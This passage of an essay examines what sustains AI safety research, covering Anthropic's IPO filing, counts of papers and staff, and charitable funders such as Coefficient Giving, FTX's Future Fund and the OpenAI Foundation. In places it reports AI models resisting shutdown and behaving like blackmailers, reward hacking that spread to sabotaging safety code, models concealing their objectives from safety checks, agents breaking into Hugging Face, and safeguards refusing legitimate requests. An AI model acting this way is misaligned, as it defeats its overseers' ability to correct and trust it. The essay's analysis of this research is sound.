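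The expected drawbacks were also real. Anthropic tells investors in its stock-market filing that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). The filing also repeats some embarrassing findings, including that AI models, Anthropic's own among them, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). A company that cared only about its legal position would probably not have run the experiments behind such findings.

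But by 2025 the incentives had also changed. Companies were selling models that wrote software, and some of these models cheated, for instance by making a program pass its tests without making it work. Programmers complained. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research.

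The researchers found a simple remedy. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but it mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train Claude, its main line of models. An engineer worried about customers and a researcher worried about losing control of AI could both have wanted this study.

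The 2024 experiment on deceptive models had no such commercial use, so worry about catastrophe probably started the safety research, and paying customers later gave companies a second reason to continue it. We don't yet know whether the less commercial research would survive if that worry faded, because Anthropic's leaders have held it throughout.

The other two predictions held up better, at least in 2025. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan published that April, concentrated on misuse and misalignment and largely set aside harms from interactions among many people and AI systems. That December, some of the company's researchers published a paper on multi-agent safety, *Distributional AGI Safety*, which considered how to control large groups of cooperating agents. By then companies were selling agents that worked in teams, so failures between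 agents were becoming a problem for customers. Safety by design still offered companies no product, and the leading ones continued to build their models with deep learning, the approach it was meant to replace.

### Failures that customers never see

Customers may give a company little reason to fix a rare fault, even one that does great damage. Suppose the invented chatbot company has 100,000 business customers that each run 10,000 tasks a year, for a total of a billion tasks a year. One fault spoils 1 task in 1,000 and costs the customer $10 each time. Another, which occurs once in 100 million tasks, leaves a security hole in a customer's software that leads to $50 million of damage.

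| | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year, all customers | 1 million | 10 |
| How often one customer meets it | 10 times a year | Once in 10,000 years |
| Total damage a year | $10 million | $500 million |

The rare fault does fifty times as much damage, but the company will hear about the common one every day and may lose customers over it. Few customers will pay more to avoid a fault they expect never to see, and a customer whose systems are broken into may not trace the vulnerability back to the chatbot. The company has little commercial reason to look for rare faults until a bank or government asks about them before signing a contract, or a well-publicized disaster alerts other customers.

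Some faults stay hidden because the model behaves well whenever anyone checks. A model with a concealed goal may do as well as one without it on every test a customer would think to run, and human feedback would reward both. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its S-1 filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

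Anthropic also uses Claude to write much of its code and, increasingly, to do safety research. If Claude misbehaved in this work, it could undermine the research or introduce flaws into future models. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that errors could compound from one version of Claude to the next "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic's own staff are best placed to notice such problems, but Mills notes that the company also warns that its models may work too fast for human reviewers to keep up. Customers would have nothing to complain about until the damage reached a product.

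Customers can also object to safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after users complained about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. If the old safeguards mostly blocked harmless questions, the update made the models more useful with little loss of safety. But customers notice only the mistaken refusals, so their complaints push a company only toward looser safeguards.

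### Safety in Anthropic's stock-market filing

Anthropic has long argued that safety helps it sell. Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and building models that appeal to large organizations. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. The claim is plausible for work on robustness and honesty, whose results businesses can see, but it applies much less to research on faults that no customer has encountered.

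When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to tell investors about the risks to its business. Two of those risks give a shareholder who cares only about profit a reason to support safety work. Lansing quotes a warning that any safety controversy or incident, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage the business, even if Anthropic was not at fault. The company also told investors that it may be unable to release its most capable and useful models if it can't manage the risks of using old models to help build new ones.

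Other passages present safety as a cost:

- **Regulation.** Anthropic has advocated rules that could limit its products or slow its growth relative to competitors, and it expects to continue.
- **Politics.** Its positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.
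- **Lost customers.** Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Nolan reports that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.
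- **Speed.** The company depends on having the best models, and acknowledges that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

These statements are better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers thought could hurt investors than of its priorities. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of a filing, so it has good reason to list everything. For instance, ABC News reports in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) that the company concedes its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. That is partly because such a filing is meant to inform people who might buy the shares.

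Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was trying to sound as normal as possible. In his reading, the filing presents alignment problems mostly as ordinary engineering and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic gave investors the reasons for safety work that they would most easily accept. Those reasons support work that keeps Claude dependable, but they would be little help to a research team whose results delayed a profitable release.

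Anthropic has legal room to pay for such a team. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts told Ortutay, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that the company has wide discretion over how to measure that benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

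*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Public shareholders could not decide this themselves, because the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. This protects unprofitable safety research from impatient investors, so a bad quarter would endanger it mainly if it changed the minds of the founders or the trustees.

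## What counts of papers and staff show

Outsiders have few ways to check whether a company protects its unprofitable safety research. Because few budgets are published, researchers have counted mainly papers, staff and job advertisements.

Companies publish very few studies of what happens to people who use their products, even though they have commercial reasons to work on product harm. If those reasons protected the work, companies should publish many such studies.

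### What companies write about

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used keywords and an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to assign each one to one of eight topics. In most of the analysis, a paper counts as half a paper for OpenAI if half its authors worked there.

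Companies wrote more and more about alignment and testing models, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Two AI models reviewed the testing papers and judged that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with what happens after a product is released. Just four papers in the collection covered moderation and filtering, which are standard safeguards in commercial chatbots.

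Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for mentions of eight areas where AI could do serious harm once in use. Each share below is a share of all the generative AI papers that the group wrote.

| Area | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
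| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addictive features | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Altogether, 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) fell into at least one area. None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

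The 4% is easy to misread because the total includes all the papers about making models faster or more capable. Strauss and colleagues counted only some of the papers in each area as safety research, from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. If those proportions held for companies alone, about 32 of the companies' 67 papers in these areas would be safety papers. That is roughly an eighth of the companies' 255 safety papers, still a small share but about three times the 4%.

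Companies clearly did more than universities only on accuracy, where their share was twice as large. This is what we would expect from the reliability justification, because customers notice invented facts and coding errors. Without accuracy, the companies' share falls to about 3% and the universities' to about 5%. These numbers are small enough that a few dozen more papers could change the pattern.

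The search terms were also narrow. Those for effects on people's behaviour included "sycophancy" and "addictive" but not "suicide" or "self-harm". The study left out the system cards that companies publish with new models, where OpenAI has since reported most of its tests on users in distress. The same method would therefore miss OpenAI's best-documented work on product harm. The data end in March 2025, a month before the OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter users and five months before the Raine lawsuit.

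### Safety papers overtake ethics papers

A much larger count covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used it to argue that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out harm to Black people. They had an AI model sort each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. Safety meant work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Ethics meant work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and is the class closest to product harm. A second round removed papers that mentioned these subjects only in passing.

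Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. Over the same period, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 (6.0%). At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, ethics papers made up only 4.2% of the total in 2025.

Safety therefore overtook ethics, but ethics still made up between 5% and 7% of papers every year while the conferences nearly tripled in size. Ethics does not seem to have lost support when interest in catastrophe grew, although its steady overall share could hide a fall in papers from companies. Silva and Oduro did not separate companies from universities, and they excluded industry reports.

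Most of the new safety papers were not directly about catastrophe either. Almost three quarters were about interpretability, red teaming or training models to behave. Only 28 of 2,182 were about biological risk, tests for dangerous abilities, deceptive models or methods of controlling them. Work on the other topics can also help prevent a catastrophe. A researcher may study the inside of a model because they fear losing control of it, or simply to fix its mistakes. A paper's topic is therefore weak evidence of why the work was funded.

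Work on the same product can also carry different labels. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or the training that makes models polite, disadvantage speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety measures, but the papers described them as ethical problems. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the racial harm in the language of safety. No safety paper named Black communities in its abstract.

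Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions put most research on social bias under ethics, so they also looked at the words used in each abstract. Their counts held up fairly well when a second AI model repeated the work on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in either class, and 85% of the time on whether the subject was central enough to count.

The definition of safety makes a bigger difference. Roytburg and Miller had earlier labelled 1,882 of the same papers as safety research, but Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27% of them that way. It put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of ethics papers. The steep growth of safety research is probably real, but the year it overtook ethics depends on how researchers define safety.

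### Addiction and loss of skills

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for two harms from ordinary chatbot use, addiction and deskilling. Deskilling is the gradual loss of an ability that people stop practising because AI does it for them. In one medical study, doctors who had grown used to AI assistance performed worse at colonoscopies. In a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, those who spent more time on ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, although lonely people may also use it more.

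The researchers searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on cognitive and mental health. Two of those were about addiction, and none were about deskilling. They counted more than 2,000 of the papers, or about 12%, as AI safety work. That is nearly twice the share that Silva and Oduro found, but the researchers used a broader definition. Misinformation, factual errors and discrimination received the most attention.

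They also searched the technical documents that seven American and Chinese developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, and cyberattacks and weapons became more prominent in the last two years. Addiction and deskilling were rarely mentioned. The search counted any discussion of a risk, whether or not the company had acted on it.

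Some of this research is unlikely to appear at AI conferences, because doctors and psychologists usually publish elsewhere. The surveys of chatbot users that Chalkidis and Søgaard discuss come from a wider literature on health, education and consumer behaviour. But engineers read AI conference papers and companies recruit at the conferences, so the gap there shows at least that the people who build chatbots rarely write about these harms.

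### Why studies of harm after release are rare

Errors in the counts explain part of the puzzle. The searches relied on keywords and abstracts, and some papers could reasonably fall under two headings. Strauss and colleagues noticed that several studies of flattery had been classified under alignment. But the errors would have to be enormous to explain everything. Even if Chalkidis and Søgaard had missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true number in 2025 would have been 100, less than 1% of the total.

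Companies may also do the work and keep it private. They have records of conversations that no university can obtain. OpenAI must have studied its records to estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that finds patterns in conversations with Claude while protecting users' privacy, although Strauss and colleagues point out that it did not cover business customers who connect Claude to their own software.

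Companies published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have held papers back for competitive reasons. But companies were writing more about alignment and testing, so a general fall in publishing doesn't explain how little they published on harm after release. They must have been particularly reluctant to publish on that subject, or particularly unlikely to study it.

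Fear of lawsuits could explain that reluctance. Strauss and colleagues describe companies' secrecy as an economically rational response to litigation and competition, and plaintiffs have already used Meta's internal research against it in court. A family harmed by a chatbot is unlikely to sue a university, and universities did publish a larger share of papers on harms in use, and nearly three times the companies' share on misinformation.

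Universities also publish so little, and fear of lawsuits does not explain why. The clearest case is copyright, on which companies had written two papers and the six universities only three. Companies had faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits by early 2025. Outside researchers may have wanted to do more but lacked the data. Strauss and colleagues propose giving them secure access to records of how people use AI products, and protecting companies that share these records from some legal claims.

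Lack of interest is more likely to explain both groups. Strauss and colleagues attribute it partly to commercial pressure and partly to a philosophy that locates the danger in the model itself and emphasizes unlikely but catastrophic events. That philosophy may well have shaped what companies study, but it is a poor explanation for the conference papers, where the topics closest to catastrophe made up only 1.3% of safety research.

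Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest a more practical cause: researchers need to publish often, so they choose problems they can measure quickly. A tester can recognize a violent image at once, but emotional dependence develops over many conversations. Silva and Oduro's figures support this explanation. About 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from systems in use. Even among ethics papers, the last figure was only 4.8%. Researchers can run an automated test in an afternoon, but to study loneliness they have to recruit participants and wait.

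Convenience probably explains most of the shortage at universities, and legal caution and secrecy add to it at companies. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that their list of causes rests heavily on their perception, so none of this is certain. They expect companies to prioritize harms that the law covers. Lawsuits and a Californian law on companion chatbots have since made emotional dependence a legal problem, so conference papers from 2026 onwards will help to test that prediction. If research on emotional dependence stays just as rare, the law affects companies' priorities less than they think.

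A company that does safety work for commercial reasons has a reason to find and fix faults, but not to describe them to competitors and plaintiffs. This undermines another assumption behind the puzzle, that a protected program would write papers. The shortage of papers is therefore weak evidence against the claim that visible harm protects safety work inside companies. It is stronger evidence that commercial reasons do not lead companies to share what they learn.

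### Papers, budgets and authority

Suppose the invented chatbot company has a product-harm team of 30 people who test every release and publish nothing, and an interpretability team of ten who write 12 papers a year. A count of papers would suggest that the company does only interpretability, and the count would not change if the company closed the larger team.

A team can also publish while it is short of resources, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did in December 2023. Papers appear months after researchers do the work, so a team's papers may keep coming out after it has closed. A short paper by two interns counts as one paper, as does a paper from a project that used thousands of chips.

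Papers show even less about a safety team's authority. When a team persuades an executive to delay a launch, the record is usually a memo or a meeting, not a paper. A strong publication record doesn't protect a team either. Twitter closed its machine-learning ethics team even though it had one.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) shows how easily a count can mislead, even within one company. Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used an AI model to judge from their titles which were about safety. The share of safety work rose over time at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic. Taken at face value, the fall would mean that the company with the strongest reputation for safety was losing interest in it.

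Readers soon pointed out that Finke had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment website, where the company publishes much of its safety research. One reader listed 15 missing items, a large number compared with a sample of 86, and Finke agreed to add the site to a later version. Another objected that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its share of safety papers. The same reader added that all three companies keep most of their work on improving models secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share of their total research is about safety.

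Finke had already warned that these counts were a doubtful guide to the companies' real priorities, and that the fall at Anthropic might only mean that its product teams had begun to write more. If safety posts stay at 20 a year while product posts grow from 10 to 60, safety's share falls from 67% to 25% without the company cutting anything.

### Staff and job advertisements

A count of staff should reflect a budget more closely than a count of papers does. In a Bloomberg column from March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) gave a rough estimate of the number of safety staff at the leading companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

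The average covers companies with very different numbers of safety staff. Mentat puts OpenAI's at around 200 and xAI's at two or three, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Olson also did not define a safety role, according to the summary. The term could cover alignment researchers, red teamers, content moderators and policy staff, and a company could double its total by including one more of these groups. The estimate is enough to show that safety staff are a small minority, but not whether a team grew or shrank.

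As with papers, safety's share of staff can fall without any cuts. Mentat notes that, days after the column appeared, a report said OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall by almost half.

Job advertisements are public and change every day, so they could show a change of priorities sooner. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the jobs that leading AI companies were advertising in early March. Over the previous year, the share of advertised jobs in sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's advertised jobs and 7% of OpenAI's. Denain and Hutcheson did not give a separate figure for safety jobs, which could fall under research, engineering, policy or law.

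The careers organization 80,000 Hours picks out safety jobs in its listings. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, from August 2025, reported fewer relevant advertisements at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. That year began shortly after OpenAI closed Superalignment, so the fall is consistent with less support for such work there, but the company could also have already filled its vacancies. A year later, 80,000 Hours listed 39 open jobs in safety, policy and security at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind. It aims to list only jobs that help with the largest risks, so its figures are of little use for comparing catastrophic-risk work with work on product harm.

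An advertisement is also weak evidence about the team behind it. Denain and Hutcheson warn that 20 open jobs could belong to a large team that is growing or to one that does not exist yet, and that a single advertisement might lead to ten hires or none. In mid-July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, at a salary of $295,000 to $445,000. The disputed closure of its Preparedness team, which had covered those risks, followed about two weeks later. A count of advertisements would have captured OpenAI's evident willingness to pay for this work but not the change to the team.

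Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes a daily archive of job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI. The archive was still being updated in late November 2026. Researchers could sort its safety jobs by the kind of harm they address and compare the months before and after OpenAI's reorganization. Because the archive records advertisements as they appear, the sample would include jobs on teams that never made the news.

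## Charitable funding and the beliefs of a few donors

Epoch AI, which keeps that archive, relies partly on charitable money. In 2026 grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, recommended giving it another $68 million over three years.

Donors can pay for work that no company has a commercial reason to do, such as preventing accidents between different companies' AI agents. They don't lose a sale when a model fails a test, and they can wait years for a result. But the work then depends on whether the donors still believe in it and have the money. Of the four things the work needs to survive, donors can pay for a team, its task and its computing power, but they can't give the team the authority to delay a company's release.

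### Whom researchers thank

Researchers usually name their funders in a paper's acknowledgments. A 2026 count covered 2,328 AI safety papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Of these, 120 credited Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The next most credited charitable funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. If Open Philanthropy had lost interest in AI safety, the researchers it supported would have had few obvious alternatives.

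Most safety papers did not credit any of these donors, though. The count also included links to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. Such links appeared in 5 of 9 papers (56%) in 2019 and 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers outside these organizations. The list includes companies such as Google DeepMind, so not all of the 150 papers depended on charity.

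These figures don't measure how much money anyone gave, since thanks for a small travel grant count the same as thanks for millions. Some researchers work at institutes that depend on a donor's grants but thank only the institute. Much of what donors pay for, such as policy advice and investigations of companies, never becomes a conference paper.

Rough estimates suggest that the field still depends heavily on one donor, but less than it did. Coefficient Giving provided nearly three quarters of the money from the main charitable funders of AI safety in 2025, and will probably provide a little over half in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may direct about $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million. Some grants pass through two funders, so the estimates count them twice.

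### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and said it could in principle spend $1 billion. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76, worth about $20 million, concerned AI.

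The fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets to award, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and they chose 60 of the 76 AI projects. One person could therefore lose faith in a line of research without ending support for the others, but all the money came from the same fortune.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned on November 10 and wrote that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised (Fortune, 2022). They questioned whether the business behind the fund was legitimate, but did not say they had become less worried about AI. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

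The totals from June don't show how many grants were still unpaid in November. Some groups never received their money. Others had received it but feared they would have to repay it, or felt they should, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement. Its main donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had made their money elsewhere, and it supported many of the same causes as Bankman-Fried (Fortune (2022)). In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it invited requests from groups working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community interested in the long-term future. They could apply if the Future Fund had not paid them, or if they wanted to return its money to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy warned that it might reject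 a sizeable fraction of the requests.

Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new commitments in these areas, although it honoured existing ones. It had less money than a year earlier, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's owner, had fallen. The pause was over by the end of January 2023. Other donors set up emergency funds, but it is unclear how much of the gap anyone filled. Five months after the announcement, a reader asked in a comment on it how much Open Philanthropy had granted through the program, but nobody replied.

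Suppose one donor has $100 million a year for safety projects and another has $50 million. Each project costs $1 million, so together they fund the best 150. If the second donor goes bankrupt, the first can keep only the best 100. Fifty projects lose their funding even though everyone still thinks they are worth doing. A theory based only on beliefs could not explain these closures, or a company's cuts after a bad quarter.

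### When a funder's beliefs changed

Coefficient Giving's recent growth is a better example of a change of belief. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a 2025 call for proposals published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it noted that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. It wanted research on systems that might harm people while pursuing goals nobody had given them, so its justification was catastrophic risk.

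By the second half of 2026, Coefficient Giving's leaders expected to have less time before AI could transform society. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of this grantmaking writes that many experts now think this could happen within a few years, and says their own estimate has shortened too. The reasons given are AI's progress, the growing use of AI agents to write software, AI companies' revenue and the writer's own daily use of the technology.

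Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and related training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. It also approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

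The change of belief can't explain all of this growth. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors, and wants organizations to be large enough to use the new donors' money well. For much the same reason, it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. That increase is faster than the one in AI safety, even though global health work depends much less on when powerful AI arrives.

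Beliefs about timing show more clearly in how Coefficient Giving works. In 2025 it set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. It has also sped up approval by requiring active agreement from only one person besides the investigator for a typical grant. This helps researchers who can't wait months, but each project depends on the judgement of very few people.

If AI progress slowed, the same reasoning could justify smaller grants. The head of grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worthwhile even if powerful AI took much longer to arrive, so any cuts would probably be less drastic than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's retreat from agent foundations.

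### Money for work on present harms

Recent announcements only partly show who funds work on present harms, and the sums are mostly small compared with those for catastrophic risk. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for projects on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is at most 3% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year.

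AI companies fund some of this work themselves. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced $2 million in November 2026 for tools to measure how AI affects children. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. A company's grant can fund research that its lawyers do not control, and Meta's experience suggests that this is valuable. But OpenAI is defending lawsuits over harm to young users, so researchers may wonder whether they would lose the next grant after an unwelcome result.

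The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, addresses present and future harms in one program. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the program. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. The foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". Its program covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

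This is also a change of belief, and it widened the range of work that could get funding. The program's work on young people could survive even if the foundation became less worried about catastrophe. The four subjects share a budget, though, so the foundation could also move money between them without announcing a cut.

### Fortunes made from AI

The OpenAI Foundation's assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion at the end, more than any other American charity had, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of this was OpenAI stock or rights to it. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year.

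The OpenAI Foundation's grantmaking has since grown quickly. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expected it to invest at least $1 billion across all its causes over the following year, including early investments towards a $25 billion commitment to two of them, AI resilience and curing diseases. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

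Only part of that money is for safety. Zaremba's program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants when it set out its plans. In September the foundation announced over $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*), and in October it announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, 2026, *Supporting Communities*).

Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have each pledged 80% of their shares to charity, may eventually give away a similar sum. Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion in January, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion altogether. Sataua (2026) calculated that they were worth nearly $80 billion by October, at the latest private price. At the price of the November share sale, they were worth $112 billion.

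| Source of money | Approximate value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The foundation already holds the shares and rights |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion at the November sale price | Founders can withdraw them; recipients undecided |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on November 23 | The company has transferred the shares; no timetable for grants |
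| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $76 billion at $95 a share | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |

The Anthropic figures come mostly from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which takes its title from the company's description of the founders' pledges. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, which puts their pledges at about 1.35 billion shares. Every $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledges by about $1.35 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. This reduced the pledges' value by about $32 billion, roughly thirty times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year.

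None of this Anthropic money has to go to safety. Dario Amodei gave the danger of concentrated wealth as the main reason for the founders' pledge, and the company has suggested that its fund could help workers affected by AI. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for donations. At least one co-founder was expected to give to a US government savings program for children. Even a small share of the money would transform the funding of safety research, since 1% of the founders' pledges at the sale price exceeds Coefficient Giving's planned AI safety commitments for 2026.

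### Checking companies with their own shares

If more of this money reaches safety groups, the organizations that check AI companies will increasingly depend on those companies' value. Even Coefficient Giving has such a connection, because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. But any grants the nonprofit makes from the stake will still depend on Anthropic's success.

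The first danger is that donors could lose their money and their beliefs at the same time. In 2022 Open Philanthropy could help the Future Fund's grantees because it shared many of Bankman-Fried's concerns but did not depend on his fortune. Donors with Anthropic shares may have similar concerns and also depend on the same company for their wealth. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the sale enriched many employees who support, or are at least curious about, effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Even readers who like the movement have reason to doubt that a thousand such donors would be independent sources of support.

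If AI progress stalled, AI shares would fall, and company leaders and donors might both decide that catastrophe was further away. A company could then cut its team working on catastrophic risks in the same months that outside researchers lost their grants. These cuts would be reasonable if the danger had receded. But shares also fall for other reasons, including higher interest rates or a serious accident caused by a model. The public would most need outside investigators after an accident, but the fall in shares would leave the investigators' donors with less to give.

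The link between donors' wealth and AI companies also has an advantage. When AI companies grow fast, donors have more to give just as powerful models are spreading and there is more to check. A safety field funded by oil shares, for example, would not get that automatic increase.

The second danger is a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation wants independent institutions to evaluate AI models. If one of them published a finding that reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation's equity would lose about $1.4 billion, more than the foundation had approved in grants in those eight months. An evaluator hoping for a renewal might choose a less awkward question even if the foundation never threatened it.

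Donations can also favour a rival of the company being investigated. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that might be deceptive, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving's staff. Its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A critic of that investigation could point to the donors' early investment in Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, even if the investment did not influence the findings.

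These conflicts are possible but so far unproven, and some donors with AI shares will sincerely want to hear bad news. Donors could reduce the problem by selling some shares and letting people with no stake in AI companies choose the evaluators. Anthropic's founders may have to wait up to a year to sell, though, and a large sale could lower the price. Paying an evaluator upfront for several years of work would protect it from a fall in the share price and from a donor's displeasure. A promise to pay later offers much less protection, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered.

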